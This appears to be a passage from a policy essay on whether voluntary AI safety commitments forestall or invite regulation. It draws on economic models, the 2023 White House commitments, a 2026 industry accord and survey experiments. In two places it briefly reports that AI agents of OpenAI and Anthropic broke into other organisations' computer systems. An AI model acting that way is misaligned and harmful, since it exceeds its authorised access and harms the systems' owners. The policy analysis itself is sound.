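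Suppose the public's benefit from a standard of strictness *z* is 20*z* − *z*². The benefit peaks at 100 when *z* is 10, which is also the standard the law would set. If organising to get the law costs the public 36, the law leaves it with 100 − 36 = 64. A voluntary standard of 4 also gives the public 80 − 16 = 64, without the cost of organising. This is just enough to prevent the law, assuming the public does not organise when the two outcomes are equal. The firms have no reason to go above 4, because a stricter standard would cost them more money and the law is already prevented.

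The public gets 64 either way, and the firms save the difference between complying with 4 and complying with 10. So the model does not support the idea that forestalling a law always harms the public. When people know what the firms are doing and can still organise, the firms have to match what a law would have been worth to the public after the costs of the campaign.

The firms can prevent a law with a lower standard when organising costs more. The benefit can also be written as 100 − (10 − *z*)², so if organising costs *c*, the lowest standard that prevents a law is 10 − √*c*.

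| Cost of organising | Voluntary standard that prevents the law | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 96 |
| 16 | 6 | 84 |
| 36 | 4 | 64 |
| 64 | 2 | 36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The firms have to do nearly as much as the law would have required when organising is cheap, but they can do nothing and still avoid a law when it costs 100. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this relationship in data on toxic chemical releases. Using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, they found that firms cut their releases when membership rose.

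Campaigners for AI rules can take some comfort from the table. Anything that makes organising easier, such as a standing caucus in the House or a coalition that already has a mailing list, should lead companies to do more voluntarily, even if Congress never passes a bill. A run of new company promises may also be a sign of strong demand for regulation, since firms that feared no law would have less reason to make them.

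### How the public can lose

The result that the public loses nothing assumes that people know the firms' actual standard. If people believe the firms have adopted a standard of 4 but the firms deliver 1, they do not organise and get 20 − 1 = 19. With accurate information, they would have organised and ended up with 64.

The calculation also treats the industry as one body. If only one of five firms adopts a standard of 4, the others adopt nothing, and the public's benefit depends on the average, then the average standard is 0.8 and the benefit is 16 − 0.64 = 15.36. The public would still organise, because the 64 it would gain by doing so is much better, so one careful firm would not prevent the law. To raise the average to 4, that firm would need a standard of 20, twice the standard the law would set, and it would bear the whole expense while its four competitors shared the reward.

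This example adds an exception to the model of Maxwell and colleagues. If the public credits the whole industry with the careful firm's standard, it believes it is getting 64 and does not organise. It actually gets 15.36, even though the careful firm has kept every promise and nobody has lied. Here trust spillover combines with forestalling, because a halo effect leads the public to treat one company's real precautions as evidence about companies that have taken none.

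An average may also be the wrong measure for the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. Pollution from several factories adds up, so one clean factory helps a little. But if the danger is that any one developer might release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the public's safety depends largely on the least careful developer. One careful firm out of five then gives the public almost no protection, and judging all five by that firm becomes a more serious mistake.

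Most of the cost of a campaign comes at the beginning, while a law can last for years. Over four years, a standard of 10 would be worth 400, or 364 after subtracting the cost of organising. To match that, firms would have to hold their voluntary standard at 7 for all four years. Campaigners who looked only at the first year would accept 4, and the public would end up with 256. The shortfall grows if the firms relax their standard after the campaigners disband, because the campaigners would have to pay the cost of organising again.

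### Promises without a regulator

Maxwell and colleagues assume that a law follows if the public organises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, also considers the case where there is no regulator to make one. In their model, activists can boycott a firm, though doing so also hurts them. When there is no regulator, the chance that the firm will regulate itself gives the activists a reason to continue a boycott, which benefits them and harms the firm. When there is a regulator, that chance benefits the firm and harms the activists. The firm then regulates itself to keep the regulator from acting, while the activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

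Whether a company's promise is a gain or a setback for campaigners depends on whether a law is within reach. In 2026 a law was within reach in California and New York, which had enacted them, and had been for longer in the European Union. A US federal law looked remote for most of the year, so campaigners there had good reason to press the companies directly. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes how, in September, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke in favour of slowing down. The order of events doesn't show that the resignation influenced them. Still, anyone who wanted change that month had a better chance of getting it from the companies than from Congress.

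A company can also break a promise after making it. In 2007, the French economist Matthieu Glachant modelled voluntary pollution agreements that no court can enforce. In his model, a polluter honours the agreement mainly because the legislature might otherwise impose something worse. The agreement is therefore only about as effective as that threat, which a polluter with enough influence over the legislature can weaken.

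The worked example can be adapted to include a weak threat. If organising produces a law only half the time, and a failed campaign leaves the public with nothing, organising is worth 50 − 36 = 14 on average. A voluntary standard of about 0.7 is then enough to stop people from organising. If the chance of success falls to 36% or below, the firms don't need to offer anything. A weak promise may therefore reflect a blocked legislature, in which case the promise doesn't explain why there is no law.

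*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government gives firms good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these schemes as a cheaper alternative to a law that governments would otherwise pass. Lyon suggests that governments may instead use them as a weak tool when political opposition has already made a pollution tax impossible. On his account, removing the scheme would not produce a tax.

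### When exceeding the law invites a stricter one

In another group of models, voluntary action leads to stricter rules instead of forestalling them. In 2008 the economist Vincenzo Denicolò published one in which the government does not know how much compliance costs. A company that goes beyond the law at its own expense reveals that compliance is cheap, at least with its technology, and the government responds by tightening the rules. This is called signalling, because the company's conduct gives the government information that the company could not convey convincingly in words.

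The earlier benefit formula can illustrate the idea, though the numbers are not Denicolò's. Suppose the government weighs the public's benefit against the industry's costs and believes that each unit of strictness costs 14. It then maximises 20*z* − *z*² − 14*z* and sets a standard of 3. If one company then adopts a standard of 9 and stays in business, the government lowers its estimate of the cost to 2 per unit, and the best standard becomes 9.

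The company that gave the signal pays nothing extra under the new law, because it already meets the standard. Its rivals have to move from 3 to 9, and if their costs are 14 per unit, each of them pays 84 more. The careful company may want its rivals to face that extra cost. Innes and Sam (2008) include both motives among the reasons economists have given for voluntary pollution cuts. The cuts may discourage environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or they may encourage tighter standards that raise rivals' costs.

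The two predictions best fit different situations. A modest standard across a whole industry removes part of the danger, so a law has less left to achieve, but it reveals little about the cost of a strict standard. When one company adopts a strict standard, it reveals much more about that cost but leaves most of the danger in place. Anthropic's precautions are strictest when it acts alone, so by this reasoning they should do more to invite a law than to prevent one, unless people assume the rest of the industry takes the same precautions.

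Officials may not respond to the signal as they do in the models, however. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He appears to have in mind the same motive as economists who write about raising rivals' costs, but he treats it as a reason to refuse the law, so a careful company's example can count against the rule it was meant to support.

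AI companies' public requests for regulation also fit signalling better than forestalling. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms act voluntarily to avoid a law. Yet in mid-September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight, and President Trump was leading the opposition to it, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Asking for a law may carry little risk when the president has made clear that he will not sign one, and a company can want some law while resisting a strong one. But a company trying to persuade Congress that no law was needed would be unlikely to ask for one.

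### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first large set of promises from AI companies in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. They also agreed to pay outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, or fifteen in lists that leave out Apple.

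The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments, as written, were a temporary measure and not a replacement for a law.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

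The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen published nothing that earned a point. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits their other figures. Three companies met two of the three indicators and none met all three, so the remaining two must have met one each. The total is therefore 8 of a possible 48 points, or about 17%.

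The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a developer has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Other scores are probably too high. The average on labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

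Even with these uncertainties, the study shows how the public could come to the mistaken belief in the worked example. Anyone who took the White House's 2023 announcements at face value would have believed that fifteen companies were doing everything on the list. At the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm little more than half of it, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies. Anyone who judged the industry by Anthropic would have overestimated the average by 27 points. But Anthropic's reputation was not a reliable guide to the ranking, since OpenAI met one more indicator than Anthropic.

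Some of the companies' actions may have been unrelated to the commitments. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, and Wang and colleagues attribute that result to market forces. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, raises the same possibility about pollution, which a firm may cut because waste is expensive. A legislator who credits a voluntary agreement with steps that companies would have taken anyway will overestimate the power of such agreements.

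There is little sign that the voluntary commitments of 2023 prevented binding rules at the time. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, Biden issued an executive order requiring the largest developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Nobody cancelled the commitments, so they outlasted the rule that should have replaced them.

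Congress did less. According to AP, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, but little came of the recommendation. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly, so the commitments aren't needed to explain Congress's inaction on AI.

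### The accord of September 2026

The next agreement looked more like a response to a threat. On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill and might introduce it within a week. Five days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a provision under discussion that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Over the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

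On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". It is 308 words long. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems
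- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

No authority can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's only passage about future law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This is weaker than the companies' language in 2023, when they presented their commitments as lasting until regulation arrived.

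People drew different conclusions from the signing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as finished (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law". House Speaker Mike Johnson joined Trump and the executives that day and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

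Johnson's promise is weak evidence that the accord forestalled a law. AP had reported two weeks earlier that he was largely deferring to the White House on AI, and Trump was already dismissing efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", so the accord did not need to change either man's mind. Better evidence would be a legislator who supported the Senate bill on September 15 and dropped it in October because the companies had promised to police themselves.

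Lyon's account of weak agreements fits these facts at least as well. An administration that had ruled out a strong law needed some response to a series of alarming incidents, and the companies gave it one that required little. If that is right, Congress would probably not have passed a law in autumn 2026 even without the accord. The accord could still have done harm by making the refusal easier to defend, and campaigners had reason to worry about that with an election five weeks away.

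The accord would have to be credible to do much to forestall a law, and it has the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the earlier commitments. They recommended precise promises that the public can check, such as by having each company report six months after signing. As IANS describes the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and have no stated duty to publish anything, so the public would find it hard to tell a standard of 4 from a standard of 1. Coverage is also narrower than in 2023. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although both companies had joined the first round of commitments under Biden.

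Demand for regulation did not visibly fall afterwards. The FTC opened an investigation into whether leading AI companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, which Baker Botts contrasts with the administration's generally light approach. The investigation might give the accord some force, because a company that announces an audit and then skips it could be deceiving its customers. Anthropic signed the accord and then circulated a draft federal bill with a binding version of the accord's third layer. According to Baker Botts, the draft would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

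Then voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress, including the Senate by 56 to 44, and approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked whoever would lead the new majority to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day, with strong requirements for outside evaluation. He did not treat the accord as having settled that question. Some Republicans also remained interested. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

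Voluntary action could still forestall a law in the new Congress, where the threat of one is more serious and the companies have more reason to offer commitments. On December 3, administration officials met the six signatories and announced the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

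The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around February 1. Opponents of a bill will then be able to point to working auditors and a new official report just as Democrats start to advance their own proposals. Supporters will be able to reply that six companies have shown that outside audits are affordable, and that a law should require them of everyone.

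## What experiments found when people learned of voluntary action

If six AI companies had outside auditors, people might see a law as unnecessary, or they might see it as practical. Researchers have tested for both reactions, but in studies about eggs, insecticides, plastic and carbon rather than AI. In a typical experiment, a random half of the participants read about a voluntary measure, and then everyone says how strongly they support a law. Because the halves are random, any sizeable difference in their answers probably comes from what the first half read. Researchers call the effect crowding out when the information lowers support for the law, and crowding in when it raises support.

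### Experiments in which support fell

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the most direct test of forestalling, a set of experiments on three groups that ask for environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach the activists. The survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel of American local government officials.

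The research covered six environmental issues. The possible laws included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks and a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. The companies' voluntary programmes were modest by comparison, but people in all three groups became less inclined to seek the stricter law when they learned about one.

The economic model of forestalling does not fully explain this result. In that model, people give up on a law because organising to get it takes too much effort. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, so someone who reasoned as the model assumes would still choose the stricter law. People may have been less enthusiastic because the voluntary standard reduces what the law would add, from 100 to 36 in the earlier worked example. Some may also have thought it unfair to impose a strict law on companies that were already cooperating.

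The number of companies taking part also mattered. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that people responded "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the abstract of the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effects were strongest when every company joined. A single careful company would not reduce demand for a law if the first wording is right, but it might reduce demand a little under the second.

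People have good reason to care how many companies take part in a voluntary scheme. A law mainly affects companies that would not otherwise comply, so it seems much less necessary if every company has already volunteered. But few voluntary schemes include every company. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite a 2013 estimate that private certification schemes, which activists had helped bring about, governed 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries.

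*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people around the time of a Swiss national referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

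The November 2020 referendum was close enough for a modest change of opinion to matter. The proposal, which would have made companies liable for abuses abroad, won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. A weaker law based on reporting and due diligence came into force instead.

Two climate studies found crowding out from measures that did not come from companies. In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel published survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where households had been saving electricity since the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Participants who first reported the energy-saving steps they had taken were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the difference was larger among people who had taken more steps. Werfel argues that reporting these steps made people feel that households were already making enough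 progress.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on carbon taxes in 2019. They told some participants about a second policy, a nudge that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Support for the tax fell when the nudge was also available, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

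When participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and they still liked the nudge as much as before. Making the tax seem less costly also helped. The first result suggests that crowding out depends on people overestimating the smaller measure, so accurate information may be enough to prevent it.

### Experiments in which support held or rose

Dana and Nadler studied a different kind of corporate action, in which companies adopt a politically disputed practice that a legislature could require of everyone, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. A related project, described in the American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, examines questions such as whether customers become more willing to support a legal ban on cages once McDonald's stops selling eggs from caged hens.

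Dana and Nadler began with two competing predictions. An announcement of voluntary action might make people think that business was already dealing with the problem and see less need for a law, or it might draw their attention to a problem that needed one. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcements could increase support for a law, though the effect differed with people's political orientation.

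*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes the earlier finding on individual companies as a moderate increase in support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for corporate responsibility.) One possible reason is that a conservative who dismissed a cage ban as an activist cause might reconsider when a large, profitable company goes cage-free. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators might use corporate endorsements when explaining an issue to the public.

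Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Separately, some learned that the company supported a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some learned that it opposed one, and the rest learned nothing about its position. Coca-Cola had in fact supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

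The pledges made no significant difference to support for the bills. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but not noticeably better at persuading people for or against a bill. This is some evidence against critics' worry about a safety-branded lab's influence on the public. People might likewise admire Anthropic for its precautions without becoming more willing to follow its advice on legislation.

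Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make opinion as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have strong views about them, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable.

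Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read the material than among people who had not. Comparing each person's own answers showed a rise of about 5 points. The 3-point difference is about one-seventh of a standard deviation, which Kim and colleagues consider too small to matter much in practice.

The small overall effect may be the result of two larger reactions that partly cancel out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But they also thought that somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought that tended to support regulation less. The researchers randomly assigned the reading material, not these beliefs, so they can't be sure that the beliefs caused the changes in support.

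Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide test. Support did not change significantly in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, it fell by less than two points out of 100, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such tests can miss crowding out that happened long before they began, because people may already assume that companies are doing something, and being told again adds little.

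The most realistic test took place shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law in June 2023. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) studied 2,051 people and found that a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their support for the law. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), measured support through political donations and voting intentions, and a repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The estimates were precise enough to reject a fall in political support, and they suggested a modest increase.

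### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Smaller measure | Law or policy | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Modest programmes by companies in an industry | Stricter environmental laws | Fell, most strongly when all companies joined |
| Kolcava and colleagues | Self-regulation of business abroad | State intervention | Fell, substantially only if the initiative was credible |
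| Werfel | Households' own energy saving | Higher carbon tax | Fell |
| Hagmann and colleagues | Automatic enrolment in green energy | Carbon tax | Fell, unless people learned how little the measure would do |
| Dana and Nadler | Announced changes to corporate practices | Laws requiring the same practices | Could rise, depending on people's politics |
| Kim and colleagues, Coca-Cola | One company's plastic pledges | Bottle deposit bills | No significant change |
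| Kim and colleagues, Walmart | One company's efforts to protect bees | Two insecticide bans and a labelling rule | Rose by about 3 points out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the industry-wide test | Voluntary action by a whole industry | Environmental regulation | No significant change in the full sample |
| Heeb and colleagues | A chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund | Swiss climate law | Did not fall, and may have risen slightly |

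How many companies took part explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest falls in support for regulation when a whole industry acted. Coca-Cola and Walmart, each acting alone, produced no fall. But participation can't explain all of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues found little effect even when they described action by an entire industry.

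The studies also differ in how far the law would go beyond the voluntary measure. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already agreed to do. A company that gives up caged eggs shows that a ban on cages is practical, and may also make going cage-free seem normal. Malhotra and colleagues paired modest programmes with much stricter laws, and the programmes could serve as substitutes for those laws. The Walmart experiment fits this pattern less well, because the laws it asked about included a complete ban and overall support still rose.

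How much people already care about an issue seems to affect the size of a change in opinion more than its direction. Opinions about bottle deposits barely changed and opinions about a little-known insecticide changed slightly, as Kim and colleagues expected. Yet Werfel found crowding out on energy in Japan, where the issue was prominent after Fukushima.

The outcome a study measures may also matter. People deciding how to vote in a real referendum have heard weeks of argument, so one investment offer is unlikely to change their minds. People surveyed about an unfamiliar bill have weaker opinions. This could explain why Heeb and colleagues found no crowding out on climate policy while Hagmann and colleagues did, but so could the difference between an investment fund and a government nudge.

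Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. An experiment needs about 770 people in each of two groups to have an 80% probability of detecting an effect as small as Walmart's. Kim and colleagues enlarged their second experiment for this reason, and the Coca-Cola experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The evidence as a whole suggests that learning of voluntary action can slightly raise or lower the general public's support for binding rules. Support seems most likely to fall when a credible voluntary measure covers nearly the whole industry and people overestimate what it will achieve.

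### One careful company and a joint pledge

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' pledges change support for an AI law. Lundgren and Tallberg came close by testing invented proposals, but they did not vary what companies had already promised. Applying the environmental results to AI is therefore partly guesswork.

A single careful company clearly does not meet the near-universal condition. Anthropic's own precautions resemble Coca-Cola's pledges or Walmart's efforts more than an industry programme, so they would most likely have a very small effect on public support for a law, and that effect could be positive. The effect should be smaller still because the public knows Anthropic much less well than it knows Coca-Cola or Walmart. This would not hold if a halo effect were strong enough to make people think that every developer takes the same precautions.

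Even the small increase in the Walmart experiment might not carry over to Anthropic. That increase accompanied a belief that Walmart would not oppose regulation. Anthropic often says that it wants regulation, but people who heard about its October draft also heard critics complain that it wanted a weak law, so they may draw a less favourable conclusion about what the company would accept.

Joint pledges come closer to the condition in these experiments. The signatories at Seoul in 2024 included companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The 2026 accord has far fewer signatories, none of them Chinese. But the results depend on what people believe about an industry, and a voter who saw six well-known executives with the president might reasonably assume they spoke for all of it.

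The accord is less likely to meet the condition that Kolcava and colleagues found, because it is new and unenforceable. That could change by early 2027 if the companies hire their outside auditors and adopt minimum standards on schedule. Campaigners want companies to have real auditors, but they would also make the accord a more convincing substitute for a law.

The accord's effect may depend on which law people have in mind. The six companies had already accepted outside audits, just as McDonald's has accepted what a cage ban would require. The accord could therefore make a bill that only required audits look feasible and increase support for it. A bill that let the government suspend a dangerous model would go much further, and the accord could make it look excessive. If both happened, the accord would reduce demand for a strong law even as it increased demand for some kind of law.

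Any such shift in public opinion would probably be modest. Suppose that 65% of people support a strong AI law and that opinions follow a bell curve with about the same spread as in the Walmart experiment. If average support fell by 2 points out of 100, slightly more than Kim and colleagues found when they repeated the industry-wide test, the 65% would drop to about 61%. That would still be a clear majority, but the drop could matter in a close vote.

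The work on carbon taxes also suggests that campaigners could welcome voluntary audits while explaining accurately what the audits leave undone. They could cite Wang and colleagues, who were able to confirm only about half of what the companies promised in 2023. Amodei's comment that the accord was only "a start" may have a similar effect, though it is much vaguer than telling people how little a measure would achieve.

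### What changes when the subject is AI

If half the shops in a country stop selling an insecticide, more bees survive, but safety from catastrophic AI models depends largely on the least careful developer. If people understand this difference, voluntary action is less likely to weaken their support for binding rules on catastrophic risks than on pollution.

Precautions, like Anthropic's public warnings, can also alert people to a danger. Kim and colleagues say that voluntary action could change, among other beliefs, how serious people think a problem is, but people who read about Walmart's bees were not learning about a threat to their own lives. AI could cause much more alarm, which would tend to increase support for a law.

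Most people know little about AI policy, so their opinions might be as easy to influence as opinions about insecticides. But AI was a major issue in the 2026 elections, and many voters now have strong feelings about it. None of these experiments was designed around an issue that people care about deeply but barely understand. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, so the least informed may be the easiest to persuade that a law is unnecessary.

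Low trust in AI companies should further limit crowding out in the United States, but perhaps less so in other countries. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, respondents on average preferred governments to write the rules, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. A joint pledge might do more to satisfy the public in those three countries.

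The political result in Dana and Nadler's studies is also hard to apply. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in conflict with a Republican administration, so conservatives may give its example less weight than a supermarket's or restaurant chain's. They might pay more attention to Musk, who also asked for government oversight in September.

Survey answers also take little effort, and the effects may fade. A participant who gives a bill 60 points instead of 65 won't necessarily stop calling her senator about it. In these experiments people usually answer soon after reading a short text, whereas voters hear about AI pledges alongside news of layoffs and of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Repetition might make a pledge more reassuring over time, or bad news might outweigh it. Researchers can't tell which from a single survey.

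Results from the general public provide little evidence about campaigners and officials, for whom forestalling is more plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies do not show whether voluntary efforts give companies more credibility when they lobby regulators, or persuade activists to pressure companies instead of seeking laws. Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out among both campaigners and officials, and Hagmann and colleagues found it among people involved in policymaking.

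Those studies give the critics some support, but congressional staff may react differently from their participants. A Senate aide working on an AI bill has time to read the accord, question the companies and hear from their opponents, so she may notice weaknesses in a pledge that would satisfy a survey participant. But she may also depend on the companies to explain what their pledges mean.

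## When the company supplies the expertise lawmakers rely on

The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for members and committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Other support agencies still answer technical questions. But an aide who needs to know within days whether a proposed test for dangerous models would work may well ask someone who runs such tests, and many of those people work for AI companies.

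This dependence is one reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. AI closely matches the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do.

### How expertise becomes influence

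In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff of the University of Michigan described lobbying as a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on, so a lobbyist who brings research, draft wording and vote counts to a friendly office reduces the work needed to make progress on an issue. The office then does more of what it already wanted to do, without anyone having to change their mind.

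Suppose a legislator's office can spare 60 hours for AI, and a strong bill and a weak bill would each take 100 hours of technical work. If a company does 50 hours of the work on the weak bill, the office can finish only that one, even if the legislator would have preferred the strong one. If the company spends those 50 hours on the strong bill instead, the office can finish only the strong one. The company's choice of which bill to help with can therefore determine which one gets finished.

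In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described a different process, which she called information capture. American agencies have to consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore an important one. A well-funded company therefore has reason to submit a lot of complicated material. Officials spend their time on it and groups with less money can't keep up, whether or not anyone likes or trusts the company.

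Trust is central to what another law professor, James Kwak, called cultural capture in 2013. Writing about bank regulators before the financial crisis, he argued that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people they meet socially and people of higher status. A reputation for caution can therefore give a company an advantage that money alone would not buy. An aide who is wary of lobbyists, for example, may see a safety researcher from Anthropic as someone who shares their worries about AI, and check the researcher's advice less carefully.

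### The critics' argument

Critics of safety-branded labs mostly mean the kind of deference Kwak describes, though they often include the lobbyist's subsidy too. Their argument has four premises.

1. Hearing time and staff attention are scarce.
2. Lawmakers believe a safety-branded company where they would doubt an ordinary lobbyist.
3. The company therefore takes up attention that would have gone to independent experts.
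4. Its advice is weaker than theirs would have been.

The third premise fails whenever Anthropic takes the place of a developer that supports regulation less. Suppose we score advice from 0 to 10 by how strong a law it recommends, and give independent experts an invented score of 8, Anthropic 6 and another developer 3. Anthropic lowers the score by 2 points when it replaces an expert and raises it by 3 when it replaces the other developer, so it weakens the advice overall only if it replaces experts more than 60% of the time.

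Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a harsher version of the argument in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"). She accuses the company of getting credit for mildly supportive statements about regulation while privately lobbying mostly as its competitors do. She also says that it weakens the whole movement by persuading safety advocates to spare it.

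Her example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. She is right that Anthropic never formally endorsed it; the company wrote only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic did formally endorse SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law, so her description does not fit every case.

Elmore offers no evidence for her claim about private lobbying, and it is hard to check. Federal disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not what it said about them. Her charge that advocates don't criticize Anthropic was probably truer before October 2026, when safety campaigners attacked the company's draft bill within days after it leaked.

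### Who gets the time

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme and concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

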